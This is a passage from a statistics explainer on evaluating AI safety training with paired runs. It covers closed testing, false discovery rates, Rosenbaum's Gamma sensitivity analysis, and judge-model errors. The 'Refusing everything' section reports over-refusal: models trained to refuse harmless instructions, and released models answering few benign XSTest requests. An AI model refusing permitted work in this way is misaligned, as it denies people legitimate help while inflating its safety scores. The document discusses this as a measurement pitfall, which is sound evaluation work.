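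Hommel's method is closed testing with the Simes test for every group, so it needs only the separate p-values. Hochberg (1988), *A sharper Bonferroni procedure for multiple tests of significance*, gives a simpler version that uses Holm's thresholds but starts from the largest p-value. If that p-value is at or below 0.05, every benchmark passes. In the six-pair example, both methods also allow all three claims.

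Both methods depend on the Simes test being valid, but in the six-pair example the test gives false positives slightly too often. Four of the 64 coin-toss patterns would pass the Simes test for ABC at the 0.05 level: the observed pattern and the three in which one benchmark shows six gains. If the change did nothing, the risk of a false claim would therefore be 4/64, or 6.25%. A developer who has the scores can avoid this small excess by flipping whole pairs.

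### What closed testing gains and loses

The PROactive diabetes trial shows how much can depend on the choice of method. In the trial, 5,238 patients received either the drug pioglitazone or a placebo. The primary endpoint, the time to the first of seven kinds of event, had a p-value of 0.095. A secondary endpoint, limited to death, heart attack and stroke, had a p-value of 0.027. The trial's organisers claimed a significant result, and critics replied that a secondary endpoint can't count if the primary one fails.

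Bittman, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal testing of multiple hypotheses with common effect direction*, asked what would have happened if the two endpoints had had equal status. Interim analyses had reduced the available significance level to 0.044. Holm's procedure would have compared the smaller p-value, 0.027, with half that level, 0.022, and allowed no claim. A test on the sum of the two results gave a p-value of 0.038, so closed testing would have allowed a claim on the second endpoint. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the trial's plan had not given the endpoints equal status. One of the four authors worked for Takeda, the drug's manufacturer.

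Like a single combined test, closed testing with sums does worse when only one benchmark improves. In simulations by Bittman and colleagues with two independent endpoints and a real effect on one, Holm's procedure detected the effect 78% of the time and closed testing with sums 55%. When both endpoints had equally strong effects, Holm's procedure detected at least one 95% of the time and closed testing with sums 98%. Those effects were large enough for either method to find easily, and sums have a greater advantage when several results are borderline, as in the six-pair example. Tamhane and Logan recommend combining a sum test with the Bonferroni test within each group, which loses little power whether one benchmark improves or several do.

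### When the overall verdict doesn't carry over

In the offset variant, where C falls and a fourth benchmark, D, rises, the combined test still rejects with a p-value of 1/64. A, B and D have separate p-values of 2/64, 3/64 and 1/64, so a developer who picked out the best-looking results would announce three gains. Closed testing allows none of these claims, because the test rejects for every group without C but fails to reject for some groups that include C.

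| Group | p-value |
|---|---|
| C | 62/64 = 0.97 |
| AC | 30/64 = 0.47 |
| BC | 35/64 = 0.55 |
| CD | 20/64 = 0.31 |
| ABC | 11/64 = 0.17 |
| ACD | 4/64 = 0.063 |
| BCD | 5/64 = 0.078 |
| ABCD | 1/64 = 0.016 |

To claim a gain on A, the developer must reject the hypothesis that the change improves neither A nor C. But the losses on C almost cancel the gains on A, leaving a total of only 2. The same happens with B and D.

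This warning is right because the overall result depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the developer happened to include. If the developer drops A, B or D, the combined test no longer rejects the null hypothesis.

A fall on C is irrelevant to whether A improved, and being unable to claim an improvement on A is not evidence that A stayed the same. With more pairs and the same pattern of results, Holm's procedure would allow claims of improvement on A, B and D, and all three could be true. But a developer who predicted gains on every benchmark and published only those three would leave out the result that contradicts the prediction.

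The warning is too unreliable to replace a non-inferiority test on C. Suppose the developer had measured only A and C, and the differences on C were −4, −3, −5, −1, +6 and −2. C would have fallen in five of the six pairs, but the pair scores for AC would be 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 and 1, all positive, and closed testing would still allow a claim on A.

### How many benchmarks improved

Rejecting a group can be informative even when no single benchmark in it passes. Goeman and Solari (2011), in *Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research*, showed that closed testing also gives a lower bound on the number of real improvements in any set of benchmarks. The developer finds the largest group within the set that closed testing does not reject. Closed testing does not reject a group if the test of that group, or of any larger group containing it, is not significant. The bound is the number of benchmarks in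 the set minus the number in that largest group.

This works because, with at least 95% probability, closed testing rejects no group made up entirely of unimproved benchmarks. When this holds, the unimproved benchmarks in the set form an unrejected group, so they can't outnumber the benchmarks in the largest unrejected group.

In the offset variant, closed testing rejects ABD, because the tests for ABD and ABCD both reject. It doesn't reject AB, AD or BD, because adding C to any of these pairs gives a group whose test doesn't reject. The largest group within ABD that isn't rejected therefore has two members, and the lower bound on the number of improved benchmarks is 3 − 2 = 1. The developer can say with 95% confidence that at least one of the three benchmarks about harmful requests improved, but not which one.

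In the original example, the bound is three out of three at the 0.05 level. A developer who had chosen a stricter level beforehand would have got a weaker result.

| Significance level | Gains the developer can name | Minimum number of benchmarks improved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A, B and C | 3 |
| 0.04 | A | 2 |
| 0.02 | none | 2 |

At the 0.02 level, no benchmark passes alone but every pair does, so we can conclude that at least two of the three improved. For the same data, the partial conjunction test with a Bonferroni correction gave a lower bound of zero improved benchmarks, even at the 0.05 level.

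The bounds hold for all sets at once, so the developer may choose a set after seeing the results. Goeman and Solari illustrate this with 16 possible side effects of a drug, whose p-values ranged from 0.02 to 0.50. A standard correction that controls the familywise error rate gave no findings. Closed testing with Fisher's method showed that at least five of the ten side effects with the smallest p-values were real. A researcher who noticed that three of the 16 concerned the digestive system could also conclude that at least one of those three was real. These results assume that the tests are independent, which Goeman and Solari acknowledge is open to dispute.

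Choosing a subset of results after seeing the data weakens what can be concluded about it. Goeman and Solari analysed ten body measurements as predictors of weight in 22 men. A standard selection method picked four, and closed testing could guarantee only that at least one of them was relevant. If the researchers had named those four in advance as the only candidates, it could have guaranteed that at least two were.

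### The false discovery rate

With dozens of benchmarks, a developer may accept a few false claims to find more of the real improvements. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of claims that are false (counted as zero if there are no claims). Their procedure sorts the K p-values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 × k/K. The developer then claims an improvement on the k benchmarks with the smallest p-values.

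In the six-pair example, the largest p-value, 0.047, is below 0.05 × 3/3, so all three benchmarks pass. In the offset variant, none passes. The p-values for D, A and B are 0.016, 0.031 and 0.047, which are above their respective thresholds of 0.0125, 0.025 and 0.0375.

The false discovery rate can be low even when at least one false claim is very likely. R. J. Simes suggested the same rule for exploratory use in 1986, and Hommel calculated its risk for 100 independent tests, 50 with very strong effects and 50 with none. The probability of at least one false claim was 72.5%, but the false discovery rate is only 2.5%, because about 50 of the claims are true and only one or two are false.

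If the 50 real improvements were all in writing style and the 50 unimproved benchmarks all measured safety, every safety improvement on the list would be false, even though the list as a whole met its target. Goeman and Solari point out that the guarantee applies to the complete list, and that the false discovery rate in a selected part of it may be higher.

A release decision therefore calls for controlling the familywise error rate. Someone who relies on the claim about harmless requests is not helped by most of the other claims being true. The false discovery rate suits a developer deciding which of 50 benchmarks to study in a new set of training runs. A false lead there wastes some computing time, and the new runs will probably show that it was false. The closed-testing bound is also useful for exploration, and it stays valid if the developer picks a few related benchmarks from the list.

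Recent work has narrowed the gap between the two approaches. *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2025) proves that every method of controlling the false discovery rate is also a form of closed testing, in a generalised sense. Its framework lets researchers switch to the familywise error rate after seeing unexpectedly strong results. *A Uniform Improvement of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure via e-Closure* (Goeman, 2026) uses this framework to build a version of the 1995 procedure that never makes fewer claims and sometimes makes more. On one set of 34 tests, the new version made 12 claims at the 0.05 level, compared with 11 for the original.

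Both the 1995 procedure and Goeman's version are proven valid when the p-values are independent or suitably positively dependent. Safety benchmarks can be negatively correlated, so a developer may prefer the stricter procedure that Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli published in 2001, which allows any dependence. On the same 34 tests, it yielded six claims, and an improved version by Xu and colleagues yielded eight.

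### The number of groups

K benchmarks form 2ᴷ − 1 groups, which is 7 for three benchmarks, 255 for eight, about a million for 20 and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Goeman and Solari put the practical limit for testing every group at around 20 to 30 hypotheses.

Shortcuts give the same answers without testing every group. Holm's procedure needs at most K comparisons. For many tests that depend only on the separate p-values, such as Simes's and Fisher's, it is enough to check the least favourable group of each size, which takes about K² tests.

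The coherent signed rank statistic needs a different shortcut because its p-values depend on how the benchmarks vary together. *Permutation-Based True Discovery Guarantee by Sum Tests* (Vesely, Finos and Goeman, 2021) provides one for sums tested by permutation or sign flipping. The method quickly calculates a cautious bound on the number of real effects, then improves it by splitting the groups into smaller collections. If the user stops early, the bound is still valid but may be lower than necessary. The method can handle brain scans with around 100,000 measurements, far more than any set of benchmarks.

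Combining benchmarks that measure the same concern also reduces the number of groups. Sorting fifty benchmarks into five concerns leaves only 31 groups to test, but the developer can then make claims only about concerns, not single benchmarks.

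## How much bias in the choice of runs would undo the result

Every p-value so far for the six-pair example relies on the coin toss that decided which run in each pair got the safety training change. Many comparisons of training methods don't assign the change at random. The developer can still ask how strongly the choice of runs would have to favour the change to explain the result without any real improvement.

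### Comparisons without a coin toss

Comparisons of successive model versions are the clearest case of this bias. A new version may differ from the old one in its data, size and length of training as well as its safety training, and any of these could raise benchmark scores. Only the later version could have had the new safety training, so it was not assigned at random.

Bias can also enter when the developer trains both models side by side. Suppose the developer saves two checkpoints (copies from different stages of training) of each changed model and reports the better one, but saves only one of each baseline. If the change did nothing and the three scores varied independently, each checkpoint would be equally likely to score highest, so the changed model would outscore the baseline two times in three. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the real advantage would usually be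 smaller.

Unequal tuning has the same effect. A developer might try five learning rates (settings for how much each training step alters the model) for the changed model in each pair and keep the best score, but try only one for the baseline. If the change does nothing and the rates are equally good, so that scores differ only by chance, the changed model will score higher five times in six. It would then score higher in all six pairs about a third of the time.

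The coin toss does not prevent either problem, because the selection happens after it. Giving both models the same number of checkpoints and tuning attempts, and choosing among them by the same rule, fixes both problems.

Medical researchers often have to work without random assignment. *An exact adaptive test with superior design sensitivity in an observational study* (Rosenbaum, 2012) describes a comparison of 344 matched pairs of women with ovarian cancer. One woman in each pair had chemotherapy from a medical oncologist, and the other from a gynaecological oncologist. Over five years, the medical oncologists' patients averaged more weeks of chemotherapy (16.5 against 12.1) and more weeks of side effects (16.2 against 8.9), but did not live longer.

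The researchers had matched the women on 36 characteristics, and none of their critics objected to those. The published debate about the 7-page paper ran to 11 pages and contained very little data. Nearly all of it was about differences that nobody had measured, such as how much tumour remained after surgery. A sensitivity analysis makes such a debate quantitative by calculating how large a hidden bias would have to be to change the conclusion.

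### Gamma and the worst-case p-value

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) sets out the model that Rosenbaum introduced in 1987. Two people in a matched pair are alike on everything the researchers measured, but for hidden reasons they may have different probabilities of receiving the treatment, π₁ and π₂. Gamma, written Γ, is the largest factor by which their odds of treatment may differ:

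1/Γ ≤ π₁(1 − π₂) / (π₂(1 − π₁)) ≤ Γ

If one person has a 60% chance of treatment and another has a 50% chance, their odds are 1.5 and 1, which differ by a factor of 1.5. If the odds can differ by at most a factor of Γ and exactly one of the two people received the treatment, the probability that it was the first person lies between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ). When Γ is 1, both limits are 0.5, as in a coin toss. When Γ is 1.5, they are 0.4 and 0.6.

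Nobody knows the true probabilities, so each value of Γ gives a range of possible p-values, the highest of which is the worst-case p-value. For statistics that add up signed scores, *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* (Frazier, Heng and Zhou, 2026) gives a simple way to calculate it, which is to let every score be positive with probability Γ/(1 + Γ) instead of one half. The bias then favours the treatment in every pair as strongly as Γ allows.

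The analyst raises Γ until the worst-case p-value passes 0.05. *Comparison of Methods for Sensitivity Analysis of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* uses the term "sensitivity value" for the Γ at which this happens. Every result has a sensitivity value, because the worst-case p-value approaches 1 as Γ grows.

Rosenbaum devised the method for matched people, so applying it to training runs extends it. Each planned run, with its seed, hardware, start date and version of the training code, takes the place of a person. There is hidden bias if the developer tended to give the change to whichever planned run would have scored higher anyway. For example, the developer might have used newer code, with fewer bugs, for most of the changed models.

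Selecting the best checkpoint doesn't fit this description, because it helps whichever run got the change. For such cases, Γ could instead be the odds that the changed model comes out ahead when the change does nothing. They are 2 in the checkpoint example and 5 in the tuning example. This definition gives the right probability that all six pairs favour a useless change. It is less reliable for other results, because selection can make large gains much more common than large losses, even when the overall odds are only 2.

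The model also requires assignments in different pairs to be independent. If the developer chose one learning rate for all six changed models because it did best across those pairs, the pairs would share that advantage and the calculation would understate the risk. If each pair consists of successive model versions, no finite Γ is large enough, because the older version had no chance of receiving the change.

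### The six-pair example without the coin toss

Suppose the developer of the six-pair example had skipped the toss. The pair scores on the coherent signed rank statistic are 9, 8, 11, 10, 9 and 6. Only the pattern with six positive signs gives a total as high as 53, so the worst-case p-value is the largest possible probability of that pattern:

p = (Γ/(1 + Γ))⁶

For A alone, two patterns are at least as favourable as the data, and their worst-case probabilities add up to (Γ/(1 + Γ))⁵. B and C each have three such patterns.

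| Claim | Γ = 1 | Γ = 1.2 | Γ = 1.5 | Γ = 2 | Significant up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one benchmark improved (coherent test) | 0.016 | 0.026 | 0.047 | 0.088 | Γ = 1.54 |
| A improved | 0.031 | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.132 | Γ = 1.22 |
| B improved (the same for C) | 0.047 | 0.070 | 0.109 | 0.176 | Γ = 1.03 |

The combined result withstands more bias than the result on any single benchmark because the benchmarks agree well enough to make all six pair scores positive. A bias would have to account for all six pairs to explain the combined result, but only five to explain the result on A, where the pair with the smallest difference went against the change.

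Less bias is enough to undo stronger claims. The claim that all three benchmarks improved holds only up to a bias of 1.03, because B and C must both pass. The claim that at least one improved and none lost 1 point or more holds up to 1.22. In the offset variant, where C falls and benchmark D rises, all six pair scores are also positive, so the combined result again holds up to 1.54. A high limit for the combined result therefore doesn't rule out a loss on one of the benchmarks.

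The limit of 1.54 is also the highest six pairs can give, however large the gains. If every pair favours the change, eight pairs are enough to reach a Γ of 2, and 11 are enough to reach 3. Approximations can give a limit above this maximum. The software described in R Documentation has a setting for Γ, but its normal approximation would put the limit for the six-pair example at about 2.15.

More pairs can raise the limit, but they do not reduce the bias. Rosenbaum points out that large observational studies are in one sense more vulnerable, because with enough pairs an ordinary test will detect even a slight bias, which is then mistaken for an effect. If a hidden bias with a Γ of 1.5 makes a useless change win 60% of pairs, six out of six pairs will favour the change 4.7% of the time. With 100 pairs, an ordinary sign test at the 0.05 level will find an "improvement" about 62% of the time.

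### What a Gamma of 1.5 would take

Gamma limits how far a hidden factor can influence which run gets the change, but places no limit on how strongly that factor affects the scores. In 2009, Rosenbaum and Silber showed how to express the same Γ with two numbers, a method they called amplification. Λ is the factor by which the hidden confounder raises the odds of treatment, and Δ is the factor by which it raises the odds of a better outcome within the pair when neither member gets the treatment. The two are related to Γ by

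Γ = (ΛΔ + 1)/(Λ + Δ)

A Γ of 1.5 corresponds to a confounder that doubles the odds of treatment and quadruples the odds of a better outcome, since (2 × 4 + 1)/(2 + 4) = 1.5. For example, suppose one training run in each pair uses newer code, and that run has 2 to 1 odds of getting the safety change and 4 to 1 odds of scoring higher whether or not it gets the change. The changed run then scores higher with probability 2/3 × 4/5 + 1/3 × 1/5 = 0.6, where the first term covers the case in which it has the newer code and the second covers the case in which it has the older code. This is the worst-case probability when Γ is 1.5.

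Other combinations give the same Γ. For example, if the newer code always won, odds of 1.5 to 1 of getting the change would be enough. A confounder that multiplied the odds of getting the change and the odds of winning by the same factor would need a factor of about 2.7 to reach the combined limit of 1.54, 1.9 to reach the limit for A, and only 1.27 to reach the limit for B and C.

Whether such a confounder is plausible depends on how the developer ran the experiment. Odds of 2 to 1 might be hard to believe if an engineer forgot to toss the coin and started the runs in no particular order, but much higher odds would be realistic if changed models routinely got the newer code.

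### One bias has to explain every benchmark

A developer could also calculate the worst case separately for each benchmark and then correct for multiple testing. *Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Comparisons in Matched Observational Studies* (Fogarty and Small, 2015) shows that this is too pessimistic, because it allows the hidden bias to favour one run of a pair in the calculation for benchmark A and the other run in the calculation for benchmark C, although each pair was assigned only once.

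In pair 2 of the six-pair example, the changed model gained 4 points on A and lost 2 on C. The worst bias for A makes the observed assignment more likely than the opposite one. The worst bias for C makes it less likely, because the opposite assignment would have turned the loss on C into a gain. With a Γ of 1.5, C's worst-case p-value is 0.109, but its p-value under the worst bias for A is only 0.066.

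Fogarty and Small's method searches for a single set of assignment probabilities that would make every outcome nonsignificant at once. They applied it to 453 smokers matched with 1,253 non-smokers, comparing urine levels of two chemicals that the body makes from naphthalene, which is in tobacco smoke. When they analysed the chemicals separately, with Holm's correction, the evidence that smoking raised at least one of them remained significant up to a Γ of 7.78. At that level, the worst bias for either chemical left the result for the other significant. When the same bias had to apply to both chemicals, the evidence remained significant up to a Γ of 10.22.

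The method still tests each outcome separately, so agreement between moderate results does not help. In the six-pair example, no single benchmark passes the Bonferroni threshold even if a fair coin toss decides the assignment within each pair (Γ = 1), so there is no significant result to recheck at a higher Γ.

### A game between analyst and critic

Cohen and colleagues combine the requirement of a single bias with a free choice of weights, and describe the analysis as a game. A critic chooses the hidden bias, within the limit Γ, to make the evidence as weak as possible. The analyst responds by choosing the weights that make it as strong as possible. The value of the game is

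min over biases, max over weights, of Σₖ wₖ(Tₖ − μₖ) / √(Σₖ Σₗ wₖwₗVₖₗ)

where Tₖ is the observed total for outcome k, and μₖ and Vₖₗ are the means and covariances that the bias would produce if the treatment did nothing. With a Γ of 1, the critic has no choice and the statistic is the ordinary one for a randomised experiment. As Γ rises, the critic has more options. With the fixed equal weights of the coherent signed rank test, the analyst cannot respond. The version with free non-negative weights keeps its higher chi-bar-squared cut-off.

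To compare the versions, Cohen and colleagues use design sensitivity, a concept Rosenbaum introduced in 2004. Suppose the treatment works and there is no hidden bias, although the analyst can't know this. As the number of pairs grows, the analysis becomes almost certain to reject the null hypothesis at any Γ below the design sensitivity, and almost certain not to reject it at any Γ above. The design sensitivity depends on the effects, the noise and the test, but not on the number of pairs.

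Cohen and colleagues calculated it for three uncorrelated outcomes, with effects measured in standard deviations of the paired differences.

| True effects | Best non-negative weights | Equal weights | Best single outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.50 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 0.02, 0.20, 0.50 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

As with power, equal weights work well when the effects are equal but do worse than the best single outcome when most of the effect falls on one. The analyst's freedom to choose weights never lowers the design sensitivity, because the higher cut-off it requires stops mattering in very large samples, while the bias stays the same size. The cut-off still matters in smaller samples. In 441 pairs of smokers and non-smokers, the evidence that smoking damages the gums held up to a Γ of 2.54 with equal weights and 2.36 with the best non-negative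 weights. The two outcomes were the condition of the upper and lower teeth, so similar effects were likely. In the study of four chemicals in smokers' urine, the evidence held up to a Γ of 5.38 with equal weights and 6.28 with the best non-negative weights.

A formula from Frazier and colleagues explains why combining outcomes helps. For a sign-flip test on the sizes of the differences, it can be rewritten as

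design sensitivity = average gain / average loss

Both averages are over all pairs, and a pair with a loss counts as a gain of zero and vice versa. If an outcome improves by a quarter of a standard deviation on average, the average gain is about 0.54 standard deviations and the average loss about 0.29, so the ratio is 1.87. Adding a second outcome with the same effect raises the ratio to 2.43 if the two are uncorrelated, because a gain on one often cancels a loss on the other. The ratio is 2.06 if their correlation is 0.5 and 3.53 if it is −0.5. If noise tends to move refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones in opposite directions, a real gain on both would be especially hard to explain by this kind of bias.

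The result also depends on how much weight the test gives to small and large differences. If the treatment adds half a standard deviation and the noise is normal, a difference of half a standard deviation has odds of about 1.6 to 1 of being positive rather than negative. For a difference of two standard deviations, the odds are 7.4 to 1. A hidden bias with a Γ of 2 could account for the small differences but not the large ones. The Wilcoxon statistic gives the small ones enough weight to dilute the evidence. In one of Rosenbaum's examples, with 500 pairs and an effect of three-quarters of a standard deviation, the Wilcoxon test had 2% power in a sensitivity analysis, while a test that adapted its weights to the data had 87%.

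To test claims about single outcomes, Cohen and colleagues used their test within a closed testing procedure. In both smoking studies, every outcome withstood as much bias as it would have without correction for multiple testing. For the lower teeth, the limit was 2.26, compared with 2.17 after a Bonferroni correction. The same is true in the six-pair example. Every group of two or three benchmarks withstands bias up to 1.54, so closed testing leaves the limits at 1.22 for A and 1.03 for B and C.

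### Choosing the weights on part of the data

If the analyst chooses the weights after seeing the results, the cut-off rises with the number of outcomes. For the best non-negative weights, it is 2.74 with five uncorrelated outcomes and 4.77 with 25. If the analyst fixes the weights beforehand, it is 1.64 for any number of outcomes.

Bekerman, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Powerful Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis via Sample Splitting in an Observational Study*, use a randomly chosen quarter of the pairs to find the weights that withstand the most bias. They then test that one combination on the other three-quarters, with the lower cut-off. The test doesn't use the first quarter, so the weights count as fixed in advance.

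If the sample is split, the analyst must commit to weights before the critic chooses the bias, which reverses the order of play. Moving first can hurt the analyst. If all the weight must go on one benchmark, the critic can choose the bias that does the most damage there, even if another benchmark would have withstood it. Bekerman and colleagues prove that moving first is no disadvantage if the permitted weights form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two permitted choices is also permitted. A choice among single benchmarks does not meet this condition, but non-negative weights that add up to 1 do, so the split-sample test with those weights has the same design sensitivity as the game on the full sample.

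In their simulations with 300 pairs and 5 to 25 outcomes, splitting usually gave more power despite the smaller sample. The advantage grew with the number of outcomes and shrank when the outcomes were correlated or there were 1,000 pairs.

Bekerman and colleagues then used the method to study whether growing up in poverty worsens risk factors for heart disease. They matched 4,027 American children and adolescents from families below the poverty line with others from families above it. The overall finding of harm held up to a Γ of about 3.05 with splitting, and up to 1.67 with the full-sample method. Not all of this difference comes from the weights, because the researchers also used the first quarter of the data to redesign their measure of diet and to choose a test statistic for each hypothesis.

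Nearly all the robustness came from one outcome, blood cotinine, which indicates exposure to tobacco. With splitting but no allowance for bias, the study also found less vigorous exercise among adolescents in poverty and larger waists for their height among girls. The exercise finding for boys disappeared at a Γ of 1.05, and by 1.15 only the cotinine findings were left. Someone who saw only the overall figure of 3.05 might have thought the evidence on exercise was equally strong.

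Splitting suits a developer with dozens of benchmarks and hundreds of pairs, but few developers could afford to train that many. It is useless with six pairs. Setting aside one leaves five, and a result from five pairs can stay significant at the 0.05 level only up to a Γ of 1.22. Setting aside two leaves four, which are too few for any test to reach significance at that level.

### Confounders that affect benchmarks unequally

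A single Γ does not show which benchmarks the hidden factor affects. Frazier and colleagues argue that this can make a combined result look more robust than it is. In the gum study, for example, some smokers may also have used chewing tobacco. People often place it beneath the upper lip, so it would probably damage the upper teeth more than the lower. In a training experiment, longer training for the changed models might greatly improve resistance to jailbreaks but hardly alter the answers to harmless requests.

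Frazier and colleagues give the confounder an effect Λ on treatment and a separate strength Δₖ for each outcome. They also consider several confounders, each affecting a different outcome. Their more important departure from the usual method is to treat the outcomes as random. The usual calculation fixes the scores in each pair, so bias can only influence which run received the treatment. If one run is better on A and worse on C, it stays that way under any bias, so no bias can create agreement between the benchmarks. In the new calculation, the confounder also influences the outcomes and may be the reason the benchmarks agree.

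Combining outcomes can lose its advantage if a confounder strong enough to decide both outcomes can make them agree. For two uncorrelated outcomes with effects of a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual design sensitivity was 2.43 for the sum and 1.87 for either outcome alone. With such a confounder, a factor of 1.87 in the odds of treatment is enough to undo the combined result as well.

The confounder also doesn't have to affect every outcome. In another calculation, the treatment truly improved both outcomes, and the first had three-quarters of the weight. A confounder closely tied to the treatment could undo the combined result by doubling the odds of a better score on the first outcome, without affecting the second. The six-pair example has the same weakness because the pair scores from A and B alone are all positive, so a hidden advantage that helped only with harmful requests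 could produce the whole result.

Several weak confounders can also bias the result as much as a single strong one, because their effects on the odds of treatment multiply. Two that each multiply the odds by 1.37 are equivalent to one that multiplies them by 1.87. In the six-pair example, three separate advantages that each decide the score on one benchmark would reach a combined factor of 1.54 if each raised the odds of getting the change by only about 16%.

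Frazier and colleagues reanalysed the 441 pairs from the gum study, choosing the best non-negative weights under each set of assumptions.

| Assumption about the hidden confounder | Significant up to |
|---|---|
| Influences treatment only (the usual Γ) | 2.76 |
| Also influences both outcomes equally | 2.52 |
| Influences them unequally, least favourable case | 2.30 to 2.38 |
| Influences them unequally, most favourable case | 3.29 to 8.89 |

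The ranges reflect different balances between the confounder's effects on smoking and on the teeth. The limit drops modestly, by at most 0.46. At the lowest limit, a confounder would still have to triple the odds of daily smoking and multiply the odds of worse lower teeth by 5 and of worse upper teeth by 24. The choice of test statistic mattered almost as much. Cohen and colleagues had obtained 2.36 from the same pairs under the usual assumptions, using a statistic that limits the influence of very large differences.

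The new models also assume that, once the measured and hidden confounders are known, the differences that would occur without treatment are independent across outcomes. Benchmark scores from one training run are unlikely to satisfy this, because random variation in the run can affect several scores together. The developer would have to treat that variation as another confounder or accept that the calculation is only approximate. The large-sample results are also of little use with six pairs. If a confounder determined which run did better on every benchmark, a total of 53 would still require all six pairs to favour the change, so the limit would remain 1.54.

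A developer can often measure a suspected bias directly, unlike someone studying smoking, who cannot rerun their subjects' lives. If the changed models were trained with newer code, the developer could train several baselines with each version of the code and compare their scores on all the benchmarks. This would show how much the newer code affects each score, so the developer would not have to guess the values of Δₖ. If the developer has enough computing power for that, it may be better to train new pairs of models with the same code and toss a coin to decide which model in each pair gets the change.

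## Errors that all benchmarks share

A coin toss decides which run in a pair gets the safety training change, but it does not affect how the developer scores the runs. Suppose the change only makes the model's replies more polite and better organised. If one automated judge scores all three benchmarks and favours such replies, every score can rise in every pair while the model gives away the same information as before. The test correctly rejects its null hypothesis because the change did raise the scores, but the higher scores do not show that the model behaves more safely.

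Each paired difference has two parts:

d = τ + (e₁ − e₀)

where τ is the true effect on behaviour, e₁ is the error in the changed model's score and e₀ is the error in the baseline's. A judge that adds 10 points to every score does no damage, since the two errors cancel. They stop cancelling when the change alters the replies in a way that affects the error. All the benchmarks with the same source of error may then move together, just as they would after a real improvement. More pairs give a more precise estimate of the sum but can't separate its parts. Gamma doesn't cover this problem either, since it concerns which run gets the change, and the error remains after a perfectly fair toss.

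### Judges that react to style

Many safety benchmarks rely on a judge model to label each reply harmful or harmless. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested how much the labels depend on the wording of the judge's instructions. Six models answered 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same replies under twelve sets of instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of replies labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3, but only from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1. The wording mattered most for requests involving copyright, where people can reasonably disagree about what is harmful.

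Even if a developer uses the same instructions throughout, the effect of their wording may not cancel in the subtraction. In Zhang's results, the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 was 1.6 points with one wording and 16.7 with another. The distortion should usually be smaller between a changed model and its baseline, because they are more alike than those two models. But safety training often changes the style of replies, and style affects judges' verdicts. Zhang cites a 2025 study by Eiras and colleagues, which found that small changes in style could increase the share of harmful replies a judge missed by up to 24 points.

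Suppose h is the true share of harmful replies, s is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches (its sensitivity) and t is the share of harmless replies that it passes (its specificity). The judged share of harmful replies is

h·s + (1 − h)(1 − t)

If s and t are the same for both models in a pair, the judged difference is the true difference multiplied by s + t − 1. An imperfect judge then shrinks a real improvement but can't create one where none exists. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses this relationship to correct a model's score, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses it to adjust the threshold of a hypothesis test. Both papers estimate the judge's error rates from a sample of human-labeled replies.

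The danger comes when the change alters s or t. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a way to make audio-language models refuse harmful requests, checked its judge against 500 replies labelled by people who didn't know the judge's verdicts. The judge had called 43 of the 314 safe replies unsafe and 3 of the 186 unsafe replies safe, so t was 0.86 and s was 0.98. The paper infers that its measured improvement is, if anything, too small. That follows if the judge's error rates are the same with and without the method. But the paper attributes the false alarms to replies that touch on a dangerous topic without giving harmful help. A method that replaced such replies with short refusals would remove the false alarms too, so the judged harm rate of a model that never gave a harmful reply could fall from about 14% to almost zero.

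Correcting the scores with fixed error rates doesn't solve this. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the error that remains when s₀ and t₀ come from one set of replies and the true values for another set are s* and t*:

bias = [h(s* − s₀) + (1 − h)(t₀ − t*)] / (s₀ + t₀ − 1)

Suppose a developer estimates sensitivity (s₀ = 0.98) and specificity (t₀ = 0.86) from the baselines' replies, 10% of which are harmful. If the changed model is equally harmful but its style raises specificity to 0.90, its corrected harm rate will be 4.3 percentage points too low. This false gain is larger than any of the average gains in the six-pair example.

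### Refusing everything

A model can also score well on every harm benchmark by refusing every request. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) produced two models like this while testing a theory about fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse 1,000 harmless instructions, which had been reworded to make the model more likely to refuse. One version learned a single refusal sentence, and the other learned 154 different refusals.

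Both models got perfect results on 520 harmful prompts by two separate measures. Every reply contained a refusal phrase, and a judge gave every reply the lowest possible harm score. But the first model also refused all 200 harmless test instructions, using the same sentence each time. The second refused 66.5% of them, compared with 3% before training. The safety results matched the theory's prediction, but the researchers did not count them as support, because a model that refuses indiscriminately passes these tests whether or not the theory is true.

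Released models show a milder form of the pattern. *SABER* (Hu, Tang et al., 2026) ran 13 models on nine existing benchmarks, eight of which measure unsafe behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 had unsafe rates of 1.2% or less on six of the eight. On the ninth, XSTest, it answered only 32.2% of the harmless requests. GPT-5.4 answered 53.6%, and the other eleven models answered between 57% and 68%. The paper concludes that part of the two models' apparent safety comes from over-refusal, but a comparison between models can't show how much.

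### Changes in general ability

A more capable model may score higher on safety benchmarks because it understands the questions better. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, 0.81 for TruthfulQA and 0.79 for MT-Bench, which rates conversations. It was −0.67 for a test of sycophancy, on which the more capable models did worse. According to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the research, about half the benchmarks correlated highly with capability.

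Giving both runs in a pair the same compute removes one source of extra ability, but better-written training examples could still make the changed model better at following instructions.

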